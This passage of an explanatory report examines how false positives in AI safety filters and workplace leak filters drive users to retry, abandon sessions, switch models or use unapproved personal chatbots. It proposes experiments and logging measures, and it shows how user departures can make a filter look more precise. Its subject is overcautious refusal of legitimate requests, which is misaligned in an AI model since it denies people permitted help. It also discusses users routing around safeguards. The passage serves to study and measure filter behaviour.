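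| Real leaks flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Total alerts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Uninvestigated rate | 80% | 0% |
| Real leaks that staff find | 19 | 70 |

The broad filter has better recall, but staff reading a random fifth of its alerts would find only 19 leaks. Ranking the alerts by risk would narrow the gap. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) cites Chess and McGraw's warning that too many false positives can lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool.

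### Testing whether false positives are the cause

Several other explanations fit the evidence on unapproved AI use at least as well as false positives do. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools provided by their employer, so price and easy access probably matter. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) found that reported uses were mostly ordinary tasks such as drafting, coding and analysis, which suggests that convenience is also a reason.

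Some people may not know the rules. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a survey of staff at one software organization, 41 of 65 respondents weren't aware of any AI policy and another 18 were unclear about its details. Other people knowingly break the rules. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI where their employers had banned it. They valued the productivity gain too much to give it up, and a more precise filter would not have helped them.

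Each explanation predicts that a different change would reduce unapproved use:

| Suspected cause | Change to test |
|---|---|
| False positives | Loosen the filter on the approved tool |
| Price | Pay for licenses |
| Convenience | Put the approved tool inside programs that staff already use |
| Slow approval | Decide requests within a day |
| Unclear rules | Send staff a one-page policy |

The simplest test is to compare users' behavior before and after a change in the filter's threshold. If retries and departures fall, false positives may have been causing them, but something else may have changed at the same time. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 and released a new model in September, so either could explain a rise in biologists' use that autumn. Comparing biologists with users in fields where the filter stayed the same would remove the effect of changes that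 affected both groups equally.

A randomized test is more convincing. The operator assigns accounts at random to the old threshold or a looser one, then compares how many people in each group leave. Employers should randomize whole teams, because colleagues share tools and habits. The test would show how the threshold affects departures overall, but reviewers would also have to label the affected requests to learn whether legitimate users are the ones staying.

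Most users never come near the threshold, so a real effect can be hard to detect. Suppose 5% of accounts send a request that only the old threshold would block, and the block raises their chance of leaving that month from 5% to 15%. Across all accounts, the departure rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%, and the test would need about 31,000 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the operator records what both thresholds would have done and compares only the affected accounts, it needs about 140 of them in each group, which means starting with roughly 2,800 accounts per group.

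Loosening a safety filter for an experiment can expose people to harm. Kireyev considers this a major obstacle and notes that companies building on another developer's model can't change its refusals. An operator can limit the test to the least dangerous part of the safety margin, or compare existing requests that scored just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be similar except that one was blocked, but the result applies only to borderline requests.

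### What to log after a block

Five measures cover most of what an operator can observe. The time limits in the table are suggestions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | Share of blocks followed by a similar request within 10 minutes | Attackers retry too |
| Abandoned sessions | Share of blocks with no further message for 30 minutes | Some users would have stopped anyway |
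| Model switches | Share of blocks after which the user picks another model | The log misses other companies' models |
| Exception requests | Requests per 1,000 blocks, the share approved and the median wait | People who expect no help don't ask |
| Return rate | Share of blocked users still active 30 days later | Prices and rival products also affect it |

The operator should also calculate the retry, abandonment and return rates for similar requests that the filter let through, since only the difference between the two sets of rates can be due to the block. It should count automatic fallbacks separately from switches that the user chose. It should count several retries of one question as one episode, so that the users who retry most don't have too much weight in the figures.

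Exception requests are the easiest signal to misread. A fall in requests could mean that the filter has improved or that staff have given up on the process. Half of the employees in Kirlappos's interviews described their company's helpdesk as unreliable, slow or useless, and some preferred not to use it. Applications for verified access can be misread in the same way.

### How departures make a filter look better

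When wrongly blocked users leave, their requests no longer add to the filter's false positives. In the invented example in the next table, the filter flags 10% of biologists' harmless requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, and then four-fifths of the biologists stop using the product.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists' harmless requests | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 |
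| Other users' harmless requests | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful requests rightly flagged | 900 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 7.6% | 24% |

Precision has tripled and the false-positive rate has fallen by about 70%, although the filter has not changed. An operator who looked only at these figures might conclude there was room to make the filter stricter.

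Calculating the rate for each field and weighting the fields by the original mix of users corrects this. In this example, the corrected rate is 1.1% both times. But the correction fails if the biologists who stay are those whose topics rarely trigger the filter, because the rate among biologists then falls too. A more dependable check is to save a sample of harmless requests from before the departures and run it through every later version of the filter.

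The operator should also follow everyone who was active at the start, including those who later left, and compare their return rates by number of wrong blocks. Heavy users get more blocks and are also more loyal, so the operator must compare people with similar levels of use. It should look especially closely at the first few failures. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which a single failure preceded about 45% of long-term departures, and three or fewer preceded 90%. Those failures weren't all filter errors, and some of the users might have left anyway.

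Departures caused by silent degradation are harder still to trace, because the people who leave may never have known that a filter fired.

### When driving users away is the purpose

Defenders of strict filters can reply that friction also deters misuse. Someone with a passing interest in causing harm may give up after one refusal. Kireyev's data also fit this argument, because he studied risky prompts and some of the people who stopped presumably had harmful aims. Loose rules have drawbacks too. In its 2024 audit *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution*, TIGTA, the watchdog for the US tax agency, recommended more restrictive leak-filter rules to help prevent deliberate data theft.

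A safety filter may have done its job if it makes someone planning an attack switch to a less capable tool. A user who moves to another company's weaker model ends up in much the same position as one whose request falls back to an older Claude model. This argument fails if the other tool is just as good at the dangerous task, as it was for the vulnerabilities Amazon reported.

A leak filter can defeat its purpose if it drives employees to personal chatbot accounts, where they may paste confidential text without their employer seeing it. Suppose a filter prevents 50 disclosures a month, but its false positives push 100 employees onto personal accounts. If each of them discloses something sensitive once every two months, that adds 50 disclosures a month, and the filter produces no net reduction.
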